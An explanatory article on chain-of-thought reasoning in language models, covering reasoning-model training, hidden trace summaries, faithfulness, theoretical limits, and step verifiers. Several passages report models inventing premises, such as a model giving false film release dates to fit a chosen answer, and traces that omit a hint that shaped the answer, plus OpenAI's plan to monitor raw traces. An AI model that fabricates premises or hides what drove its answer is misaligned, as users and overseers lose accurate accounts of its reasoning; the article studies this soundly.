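# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning and Its Limits When Information Is Missing or Out of Date

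## What chain-of-thought is and what can be asked of it

Chain-of-thought is the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps, in words or symbols, before its final answer. For example, to work out how many tennis balls Roger has after buying more, a model first writes how many he started with, then how many are in the cans he bought, then the sum, and finally the answer. The text of these steps is called a trace. Early users had to prompt for a trace, but the leading commercial models of 2026 write one by default, and on some of them users cannot turn it off.

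Because a trace reads like an explanation, people check it for mistakes and take it as a record of how the model got to its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on the method from 2024 and 2025. They found that 217 rested a central claim on the trace as an account of the model's internal computation, though this figure is an estimate because a language model did the sorting. Whether a trace can support such a claim depends on several properties, and in practice a trace can have some of them without the others. Its steps can follow correctly from a false premise, and its argument can be flawless even though the model reached the answer some other way.

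### How a language model produces text

A language model estimates which token comes next in a text. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model returns a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it, which *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a primer on the network design behind most current models, writes as p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). A program picks either the most probable token or a weighted random draw, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. A thousand-word answer takes more than a thousand runs of the model.

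The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies at the start. The context is everything the model can read when producing one answer, including the prompt, other instructions, documents, notes and earlier turns of the conversation. The model's own output is added to the context as it is generated. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* puts the length of a reasoning trace at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, all of which take up space in the context.

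The written steps in a chain of thought affect the answer because they become part of the model's input. Given a prompt x and a trace z, the model draws its answer from p(answer | x, z) rather than p(answer | x). A subtotal written in the second line is still in the input when the model computes the fifth, whether or not it is correct. Nothing marks which steps are wrong or who wrote them. In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, the computer scientist Alona Fyshe points out that researchers can stop a model, edit its trace and restart it, and the model cannot distinguish the edited text from its own.

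Some steps use premises, which are facts that the steps do not derive. A premise can come from the prompt, a document, or the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can recall from its trained weights. Parametric knowledge extends to a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Newer material can come from retrieval, in which software fetches documents or stored notes and adds them to the context before the model answers. Once a premise is in the context, later steps can build on it regardless of where it came from.

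### From worked examples to trained reasoning

The idea is a little older than the name. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" while adding long numbers or working out what a computer program would do. Models that answered in one pass did badly on these tasks. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without additional training by using a few-shot prompt, which is a prompt that contains a few examples. Theirs had eight, each with a question, a few sentences of reasoning and an answer, and the model continued the pattern on a new question. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, the worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models at the time.

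A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model could do without the examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, though eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7%. The procedure runs the model twice. The first run takes the question and the added sentence and returns a trace. The second run takes a single text containing the question, the trace and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and only has to complete the phrase.

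In both methods a person still had to ask for the steps. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long trace before it responds, without being asked. A model trained to do this is called a reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of output more likely.

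OpenAI gave few details of its recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave many, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question the model wrote 16 attempts. Simple rules, such as comparing a math answer with the known result or running code against test cases, assigned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Each attempt then received an advantage,

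A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward. Training raised the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowered that of the rest, within limits on how far one update could move the model. Over the course of training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer too, and came to include passages that went back over earlier steps, although DeepSeek had given the model no examples of such writing.

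The reward in that recipe depended only on the final answer and the format, not on whether any particular step was true or whether the trace accurately described how the model reached the answer. Traces may well acquire those properties anyway when they help produce right answers. Because the first version mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language when training the released model, and accepted slightly worse performance in return for readability.

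### The trace and its summary

Most users of commercial reasoning models never see the raw trace. OpenAI hid o1's trace and showed a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and a plan to monitor the raw trace for signs of misbehavior, which it believed required not training the trace to look acceptable. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary and no setting returns the original. The newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar "thought summaries". The main exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass along the raw text from its own open-weight models.

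This limits what outsiders can examine. A summary can omit a step or hide an error, so readers can't reliably judge the trace by whether its summary contains mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) excludes OpenAI's reasoning models because the company had never shown their raw traces.

### One journey, four traces

Suppose a traveler asks a model when they will reach Carrow by rail if they take the first train after nine from Aldham and change at Milbury. (The towns are invented.) The ride to Milbury takes 48 minutes, and changing platforms takes two. Trains for Carrow leave Milbury at five past every hour and take 35 minutes. The only other fact the model needs is the departure time from Aldham, which is 9:24 in this year's timetable.

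| Version | Source of the departure time | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | This year's timetable, in the prompt | The train leaves Aldham at 9:24. The ride takes 48 minutes, so it reaches Milbury at 10:12. The 10:05 has gone. The next train leaves at 11:05 and takes 35 minutes. | 11:40 |
| Arithmetic slip | This year's timetable, in the prompt | The train leaves Aldham at 9:24. The ride takes 48 minutes, so it reaches Milbury at 10:02. The next train leaves at 10:05 and takes 35 minutes. | 10:40 |
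| Invented time | None: the prompt omits it | The train leaves Aldham at 9:10. The ride takes 48 minutes, so it reaches Milbury at 9:58. The next train leaves at 10:05 and takes 35 minutes. | 10:40 |
| Outdated time | Last year's timetable, in the prompt | The train leaves Aldham at 9:06. The ride takes 48 minutes, so it reaches Milbury at 9:54. The next train leaves at 10:05 and takes 35 minutes. | 10:40 |

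A step is valid if it follows from the premises and the steps before it, whether or not the premises are true. Reasoning is sound if its steps are valid and its premises are true at the time of the question. The arithmetic slip makes its step invalid, because 48 minutes after 9:24 is 10:12, not the 10:02 given in the trace. Anyone can catch this error from the trace alone.

The traces with the invented time and the outdated time both pass the same check. Forty-eight minutes after 9:10 is 9:58, and 48 minutes after 9:06 is 9:54. Both arrivals leave time for the 10:05. The two traces read as well as the sound one and are, if anything, tidier because they include no missed connection. The answer doesn't reveal the fault either, because all three faulty traces end at 10:40. A traveler who trusts any of them will reach Carrow an hour later than expected.

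A reader can find the invented time only by comparing the trace with the prompt, where 9:10 never appears. Even then, the model might have recalled the time from its training data, and the trace would look the same either way. The departure time is a missing premise, meaning a fact that the question needs for a unique answer but the input does not supply. Here any departure up to 9:15 leads to 10:40, and any from 9:16 to 10:15 leads to 11:40. Unless the model can reliably recall the time, it should abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer by saying what is missing, asking for it, or saying "I don't know."

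Comparing the trace with the prompt does not reveal that the 9:06 departure is outdated, because 9:06 is in the timetable the traveler pasted in. It is stale information, which was once correct but has since been superseded. Finding the error requires checking the current timetable, or at least the date on the old one. This matters for scoring traces. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of scoring methods, distinguishes validity from groundedness. A step is grounded if it is true according to the query and any documents that come with it. The survey's example is the false step that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The step is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. The outdated departure time is wrong but passes both tests, because it matches the timetable and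 the arithmetic based on it is correct.

Models can also invent premises about real things. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic reasoning model, a yes-or-no question comparing the release dates of two films. It answered yes in all 25 attempts. When the order of the films was reversed, it answered yes in 23 of 25, which contradicts the first set of answers. The traces supported these answers with release dates for the film *Puratchikkaaran* that ranged from 1987 to 2013, so at least some of the dates were false. Further tests indicated that the model had not learned the real date. Such a trace can look like a competent comparison when read alone. The researchers suspect that the model settled on "yes" first and supplied dates to fit, though they acknowledge that the change of wording may have altered which dates it recalled.

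### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

The dispute about the films is about faithfulness rather than correctness. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer, and it covers both reliance and disclosure. Reliance is the degree to which the answer would change if the written steps were different. If someone edits the sound trace so that the train leaves at 9:06, and the model still answers 11:40, the answer did not depend on that line. Disclosure is whether the trace mentions a factor known to have affected the answer, such as a hint that researchers planted in the prompt. Barez and colleagues imagine a model asked to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, with a false hint in the prompt that the sides add up to 32. The model may work through the problem properly, write 32 instead of 30 in the last line, and never mention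 the hint.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a faithful trace can be wrong. The outdated-timetable trace may accurately report how the model got to 10:40. A trace can also be unfaithful even though every line in it is true. For example, the model could take 11:40 from a passing remark by the traveler and then write a sound trace to support it. A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the trace is sound or faithful. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that ended in correct answers and found two that had got there by coincidence. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), statistical measures of unfaithfulness showed no consistently clear association with answer correctness across the datasets and models studied.

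Papers use these words differently. Lee and Hockenmaier report that "faithfulness" most often means logical consistency with the query and the earlier steps, and only in some papers means accuracy about the model's internal process. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade traces, follows the logical usage. Its grading instructions define an unfaithful step as one that does not follow from the steps before it. Under that definition, the arithmetic from last year's timetable is faithful, whatever computation produced the answer. Barez and colleagues use the word for the link between trace and computation, and they set four requirements: the steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the trace must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. They call the four jointly necessary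 but concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. The concession seems right, and it is a good reason to ask about soundness separately. A trace that accurately reports the model's mistake is more useful for finding the source of a wrong arrival time than a correct derivation that the model did not use.

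## What writing out the steps can and cannot add

Writing out steps lets a model carry out longer calculations than it can complete in a single forward pass, but it adds no facts missing from both the prompt and the weights. Both claims have mathematical proofs under stated assumptions, and the measured gains in accuracy fit them fairly well.

### The limit on a single run

A transformer is a stack of layers, and the number of layers is fixed before training. In each layer, an operation called attention gathers information from other tokens in the context, and a small network then transforms the result. A layer can handle thousands of tokens at once, but it works only from the output of the layer below. The stack can therefore perform only a limited number of operations in sequence when each one needs the result of the one before. A longer prompt gives the model more tokens to process in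 parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit because the number of layers stays the same.

Writing a token gets around this limit. The top layer's result becomes part of the context, and the next run processes it through every layer.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. The move S swaps the first two cups. The move R shifts every cup one place to the right and moves the last cup to the front. To find out whether the ball is back in the first place after the moves S R R S R R, one only has to track the ball's position. A finite automaton does this. It has a fixed set of states (here the five places), reads one symbol at a time, and updates its state by the rule qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ), where σᵢ is the i-th symbol, qᵢ is the state after that symbol, and δ is a table of all the possible changes. A trace can follow the automaton by writing each symbol's update on its own line.

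| Move | Ball before the move | Place written down |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 |
| S | 1 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 5 |
| R | 5 | 1 |
| (verdict) | | Yes |

The model can work out each line from just the place on the line above and the next move. Without the lines, it has to process the whole sequence within its stack of layers. That would be easy if every move were R, because the model could count the moves and take the remainder after dividing by five. The swaps make the order matter. S then R takes the ball from first place to third, while R then S returns it to first. A network could still merge neighboring moves into pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. But 1,000 moves need ten rounds of merging and a million need twenty, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than any fixed stack can perform.

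### How much a given number of steps allows

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that for every finite automaton there is a transformer that can simulate it by writing out its states, using one step per input symbol and one more to accept or reject the input. At each step, attention retrieves the next input symbol, the last written token gives the current state, and the feedforward network looks up the new state. The same method extends to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, with one written step for each step of the machine.

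*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each written token records the output of one gate, so T steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates.

Both papers compare the number of steps with the length of the input, n, and use standard classes of problems to describe what a transformer can solve. AC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, meaning at most some fixed power of n. TC⁰ also allows gates that take a majority vote. L contains the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time.

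| Written steps | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues, constant precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Nothing outside AC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside L | Still nothing outside AC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Every finite automaton, but nothing that needs more memory than a multiple of n | Every circuit with up to n gates, and every finite automaton |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly, the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve |

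A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because few traces of that length are possible. If each step is a single yes or no, T steps allow 2ᵀ traces, which is only n traces when T is log₂ n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would generate, without extra depth.

These results describe idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the total length. Their constructions also use simplified attention and slightly generalized normalization inside each layer, although the upper limits hold without those changes. Li and colleagues round after every operation, as real hardware does, but they allow a different network for each input length, which is why their result is P/poly rather than P.

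The claim that simulating some automata requires writing out steps also has conditions. Li and colleagues' main example is a general form of the cup puzzle, in which every move can rearrange five objects in any way. When precision grows, the claim that this puzzle requires steps depends on a standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as log n grows. With constant precision, no conjecture is needed to show that some automata require steps, because no AC⁰ circuit can do what a two-state automaton can, which is tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

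Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find suitable weights even when they provably exist. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Accuracy without steps mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options, but even shallow networks solved the problem when they wrote out steps. In a control condition, the network received the same intermediate results as extra training targets but could not read them back while working. It did worse than the networks that wrote steps, so richer training data cannot fully explain the benefit of writing them.

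### Where accuracy rises and where it falls

If steps mainly make longer calculations possible, they should help most with problems that need many dependent operations. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studying models that still had to be prompted for steps. They gathered 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Steps raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. In the researchers' own tests of 14 models, as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

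They then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program. Under three different conditions, the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan in writing, or ordinary software executed it. On many datasets, working through the plan in writing did much better than answering directly from it, so the plan alone did not account for most of the gain. The software did better still in most settings. The cup puzzle suggests that writing out the steps helps by carrying each result forward to the next operation, which a program does more reliably than a language model.

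The size of these gains depends on what counts as a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. For a stricter test, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off 16 tokens later. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher on competition mathematics with chain-of-thought than when it was asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to. Many older studies may therefore have understated what steps add in mathematics. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain across models was 0.7 points, in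 line with Sprague and colleagues' finding that the benefit is uneven.

The common advice to tell a model to think step by step has a similar problem. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this instruction on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 25 attempts at each. Compared with an instruction to answer directly, it raised the average scores of two non-reasoning models, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. It also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%.

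Reasoning models gained little from being told to write out their steps. The average rose by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20–80% longer. These models write out steps anyway, so the result is weak evidence against written steps and better evidence that the instruction is redundant. The models tested are now old, but the instruction is probably redundant for their successors too.

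On some tasks, writing out steps makes answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports worse performance on visual recognition, on classification by patterns that have exceptions, and on implicit statistical learning, where people pick up regularities without being able to put them into words. Results for commonsense questions are mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), extra thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really meant, but hurt on some physics questions and on trick questions about the scope of a phrase. The researchers suggest that the model's first answer was sometimes right and that further deliberation led it to a wrong one.

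Longer traces are not reliably better either. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with length up to a point and then declines. Hard questions tend to produce long traces, so difficulty could explain a link between length and error. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers somewhat stronger evidence. On questions about what other people believe or intend, long deliberation was associated with failure, and capping the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem.

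### Why the trace adds no new facts

No amount of written calculation will supply the departure time from Aldham if neither the prompt nor the weights contain it. Information theory gives an exact version of this claim. Four symbols are needed:

- Y is a fact about the world, such as when the first train after nine leaves Aldham.
- X is the prompt, including any documents in it.
- W is the model's weights, which reflect its training data.
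- Z is the trace, which the model writes without using any tools.

The entropy H(Y | X, W) measures, in bits, how uncertain Y remains for someone who has both the prompt and the weights. The mutual information

I(Y; Z | X, W) = H(Y | X, W) − H(Y | X, W, Z)

is the amount by which the trace reduces that uncertainty. The claim is that it equals zero.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality: if Z depends on Y only through some data D, then Z cannot carry more information about Y than D does. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states it for random as well as deterministic processing, so it covers a model that draws its tokens at random. Here the data are X and W. The program computes Z from them and from random numbers that have nothing to do with the timetable, so X, W and Z together carry no more information about Y than X and W do:

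I(Y; X, W, Z) ≤ I(Y; X, W).

A standard identity, the chain rule, splits the left-hand side in two:

I(Y; X, W, Z) = I(Y; X, W) + I(Y; Z | X, W).

Mutual information is never negative, so the last term must be zero.

Suppose the traveler's prompt omits the departure time and the weights contain no information about it. Suppose also that, given the prompt and weights, there is an even chance that the train departs by 9:15, early enough for the 10:05 connection. That is one bit of uncertainty. The model then writes 9:10. It would have written 9:10 just as often if the train left at 9:24, so the uncertainty is still one bit. A longer trace would not reduce it, and neither would a second trace that reviews the first or a vote among a hundred traces, because all of them come from the same prompt, the same weights and more random numbers. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction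 to information theory, makes the general point that "no amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

The equation treats the weights W as given, but a traveler cannot read a model's weights. If the timetable was in the training data, the traveler may well learn the right time from a trace, but that information came from the weights. For a given prompt, such a reader can learn no more about Y from the trace than the weights contain, so I(Y; Z | X) is at most I(Y; W | X).

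*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) applies the same result to tutoring. A student who works out (−2)² as −4 may have read it as −(2²), or may have multiplied −2 by 2. A model that has only the question and the answer can write at length about either mistake, but its trace adds no evidence about which one the student made. The paper notes that this does not prove such a model will become overconfident, which would take an experiment to show.

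### Making existing information usable

This is consistent with the gains in accuracy, because entropy does not measure how much computation an answer requires. In the cup puzzle, the moves determine where the ball ends up, so the uncertainty is zero before the model writes anything, and the trace cannot lower it. But a network with too few layers may be unable to compute the ball's final position until it writes down the intermediate ones.

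*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message, which can carry a great deal of information about an enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. The paper proposes a measure of information that depends on what an observer can compute. By that measure, decryption can create usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise traces the apparent paradox to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. A language model has limited computing power, and writing out steps lets it compute more.

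The same holds for facts stored in the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first show but fail to name the band that first played at that club. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. The smaller figure does not contradict the equation, since a model can infer or guess some facts from others, and the test may have missed some that were in the weights.

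In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how reasoning steps help with simple facts that require no derivation. They first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think," repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with the repeated sentence. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so part of the gain came from the additional computation. Repeated filler cannot carry an intermediate result back to the model's first layer, which suggests that it lets the model do more work in parallel rather than run a longer chain of operations.

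The content of the trace also helped. The researchers extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. For example, with reasoning off, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given the list of earlier kings from its own trace.

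Recall of this kind can also go wrong. On the same set of questions, traces whose facts were all correct led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question. A false premise that the model supplies can therefore make a wrong answer more likely, even though the trace contains no new information about the world.

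### What a search or a question changes

The equation no longer applies once the model receives outside input. Let O be a search result, a clock reading or a reply from the user. O can depend on Y other than through the prompt or the weights, so I(Y; O | X, W) can be greater than zero. If the model looks up this year's timetable and finds 9:24, the traveler's one bit of uncertainty disappears. A source helps more when it tracks the fact more closely, so last year's timetable would help less.

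Some tools add only computation. A calculator's output depends only on the numbers the model sends it, so it adds no information about the timetable beyond what those numbers already determine. Similarly, the Python interpreter in Sprague and colleagues' experiment raised accuracy by carrying out the plan more reliably, without adding new facts.

Writing out steps can still help a model decide what to ask when it needs outside information. In Xu and Yu's example, a tutor could follow up with (−3)². A student who misplaces the minus sign would answer −9, one who multiplies the base by the exponent would answer −6, and one who had merely slipped the first time would probably answer 9. (−2)³ would be a poor choice because a student who misplaces the minus sign would still get the correct answer, −8. Working this out before the student replies gives the model no evidence about the student, but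 it can help the model choose a question whose answer will provide more.

Writing out steps can also lead a model away from the source it needs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model that coordinated other tools did worse with thinking turned on. In one case, the model settled on a likely answer to part of the question while reasoning, then searched for confirmation of that guess. A neutral query would have found the right answer. In another, the model reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it.

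## Whether the steps are correct, and how they are checked

A correct answer can rest on a bad argument. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a deliberately faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They factor the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and state that neither factor is negative in that range. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The claim is still true because the correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)², and neither of those factors is negative in that range.

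Language models sometimes reach correct answers through wrong steps without being prompted to. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of 3,400 model-written math solutions, human experts looked for the first wrong step in each solution. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. These percentages are probably lower for today's models, but the error rate rose with difficulty for every model tested in 2024. Arcuschin and colleagues also found illogical shortcuts in naturally occurring reasoning traces.

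In the reverse case, every step passes inspection but the answer is wrong, as with last year's timetable. Benchmarks can filter this case out. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *LSR-Ben*, a test of error-finding in science and logic, they discarded any solution with a wrong answer in which annotators found no faulty step. This keeps the labels clean but removes errors that careful readers could not see.

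### How small error rates add up

Suppose a trace has 50 steps and each is right with probability 0.99. If errors are independent, all 50 are right with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Sound reasoning also needs true premises. With n steps, each right with probability p, and m premises, each true with probability q, the chance that everything holds is

pⁿ × qᵐ.

If the chance that every step is correct is 0.61, and the argument also relies on five premises that are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all the steps and premises are correct is 0.47. Perfect steps would raise that only to 0.77, because the premises could still be false.

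The chance of a correct answer can be higher than the chance that every step is correct, because some errors don't change the answer. If a model misreads the 9:24 from Aldham as the 9:40, it still concludes that the traveller misses the 10:05 at Milbury and arrives at 11:40.

Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption. Without it, an error rate of 1% per step in 50-step traces could leave as few as 50% of traces flawless, if every error falls in a different trace, or as many as 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of traces. Real errors probably cluster on hard questions. If the model makes no errors on half the questions and independent errors on 2% of steps in the other half, about 68% of traces are flawless. Clustering leaves more traces flawless, but it can make a model's review of its own work less reliable, because a misconception that produced a wrong step may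 also lead the model to approve it on a second reading.

Self-correction also affects this calculation. A model that repairs four out of five of its errors lowers the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a flawless final argument rises to 0.90. If the same review also introduces an error into one in 200 correct steps, the chance falls to 0.71. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites evidence from 2023 that language models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. That evidence predates models trained to review their steps, so it is a poor guide to how often current models succeed.

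### What a check of the final answer leaves open

The easiest check is to compare the final answer with a known one. Training like DeepSeek's relies on this check. It doesn't assess the steps, so the faulty polynomial proof gets full credit. A model's score could keep improving while its traces remained wrong.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this possibility with mazes, where software can check every line of a trace. Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid, and the answer was a list of moves from start to goal. Each trace recorded a run of A*, a standard search method that always explores the candidate cell with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the distance already traveled and h is an estimate of the distance left. Each entry either added a cell to the list of candidates or marked it as finished. A validator replayed the entries and rejected the whole trace if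 any of them moved into a wall, skipped to a cell that was not adjacent, or otherwise broke the procedure.

They trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One version learned from answers alone and another from correct traces followed by answers. For a third, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the search trace of an unrelated maze but kept its own correct answer. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each version solved.

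| Training mazes | Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same type | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Corridors without loops | Open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Same type | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace for a maze they solved, yet they mostly matched or exceeded the accuracy of the models trained on correct traces. When the correct-trace model solved a maze with randomly placed walls, its trace was valid only 81.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised that model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces among its correct answers fell to 43.4%. In the corridor mazes, validity stayed near 98%, so the reward had no consistent effect on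 validity.

These results show that traces can improve a model's answers even when they aren't about the problem, and that a correct answer is poor evidence that the trace is valid. The results don't explain why the answers improve. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew, so they suggested that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. Extra computation may also help, as it did when Gekhman and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a repeated sentence.

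Large reasoning models differ from these networks in both scale and training. The maze models had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and a single puzzle to learn. A large model has already learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning selects among the traces it writes for a question. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pre-trained model, but they warn that its unknown training data complicate the comparison. Their validator was also strict, since one illegal entry among thousands of tokens made a trace invalid. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to infer valid steps from high scores, but it is only weak evidence that the content of a large model's trace has no effect on its answer.

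One response is to reward the steps as well as the final answer. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that first trains a model to write its claims in a fixed order and format, so that a program can find each one by simple pattern matching and check it. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct claims. This works for a game like chess, where a program can decide whether a claim about the board is true, but most questions have no such program.

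### Scoring each step

A second model can judge steps that no program can check. A process reward model is trained to score the steps of a solution. It usually reads the question and the steps up to the current one, then labels that step right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues' 2023 work on step-by-step verification helped establish the approach, and *Autonomous Research Agents* counts it among the studies showing that supervising steps can catch errors that checking the final answer misses.

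To test a verifier, ProcessBench asks it to name the earliest wrong step or to report that there is none. It ignores later errors because nobody can easily say whether a step that builds on a mistake is itself mistaken. The score, called F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions, a, with accuracy on correct ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A verifier that approves nearly every solution gets a low F1 score. On Omni-MATH, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B recognized 96.3% of correct solutions but located the error in only 19.0% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 31.7.

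*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) compares verifiers on ProcessBench and PRMBench. For PRMBench, language models planted errors of chosen types in solutions, and people then checked them.

| Verifier | Kind | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Process reward model | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | Process reward model | 74.3 | 67.4 |
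| GPRM-14B | Process reward model | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| o1-mini | General reasoning model | 87.9 | 68.8 |

No verifier in the table is best on both tests. The general models are about two years old, so the table shows how far specialized verifiers have come, but not how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Harder tests include *Hard2Verify* (2025), for which PhD-level mathematicians labeled each step of leading models' answers to recent, mostly open-ended problems. It was created because older benchmarks no longer challenged those models.

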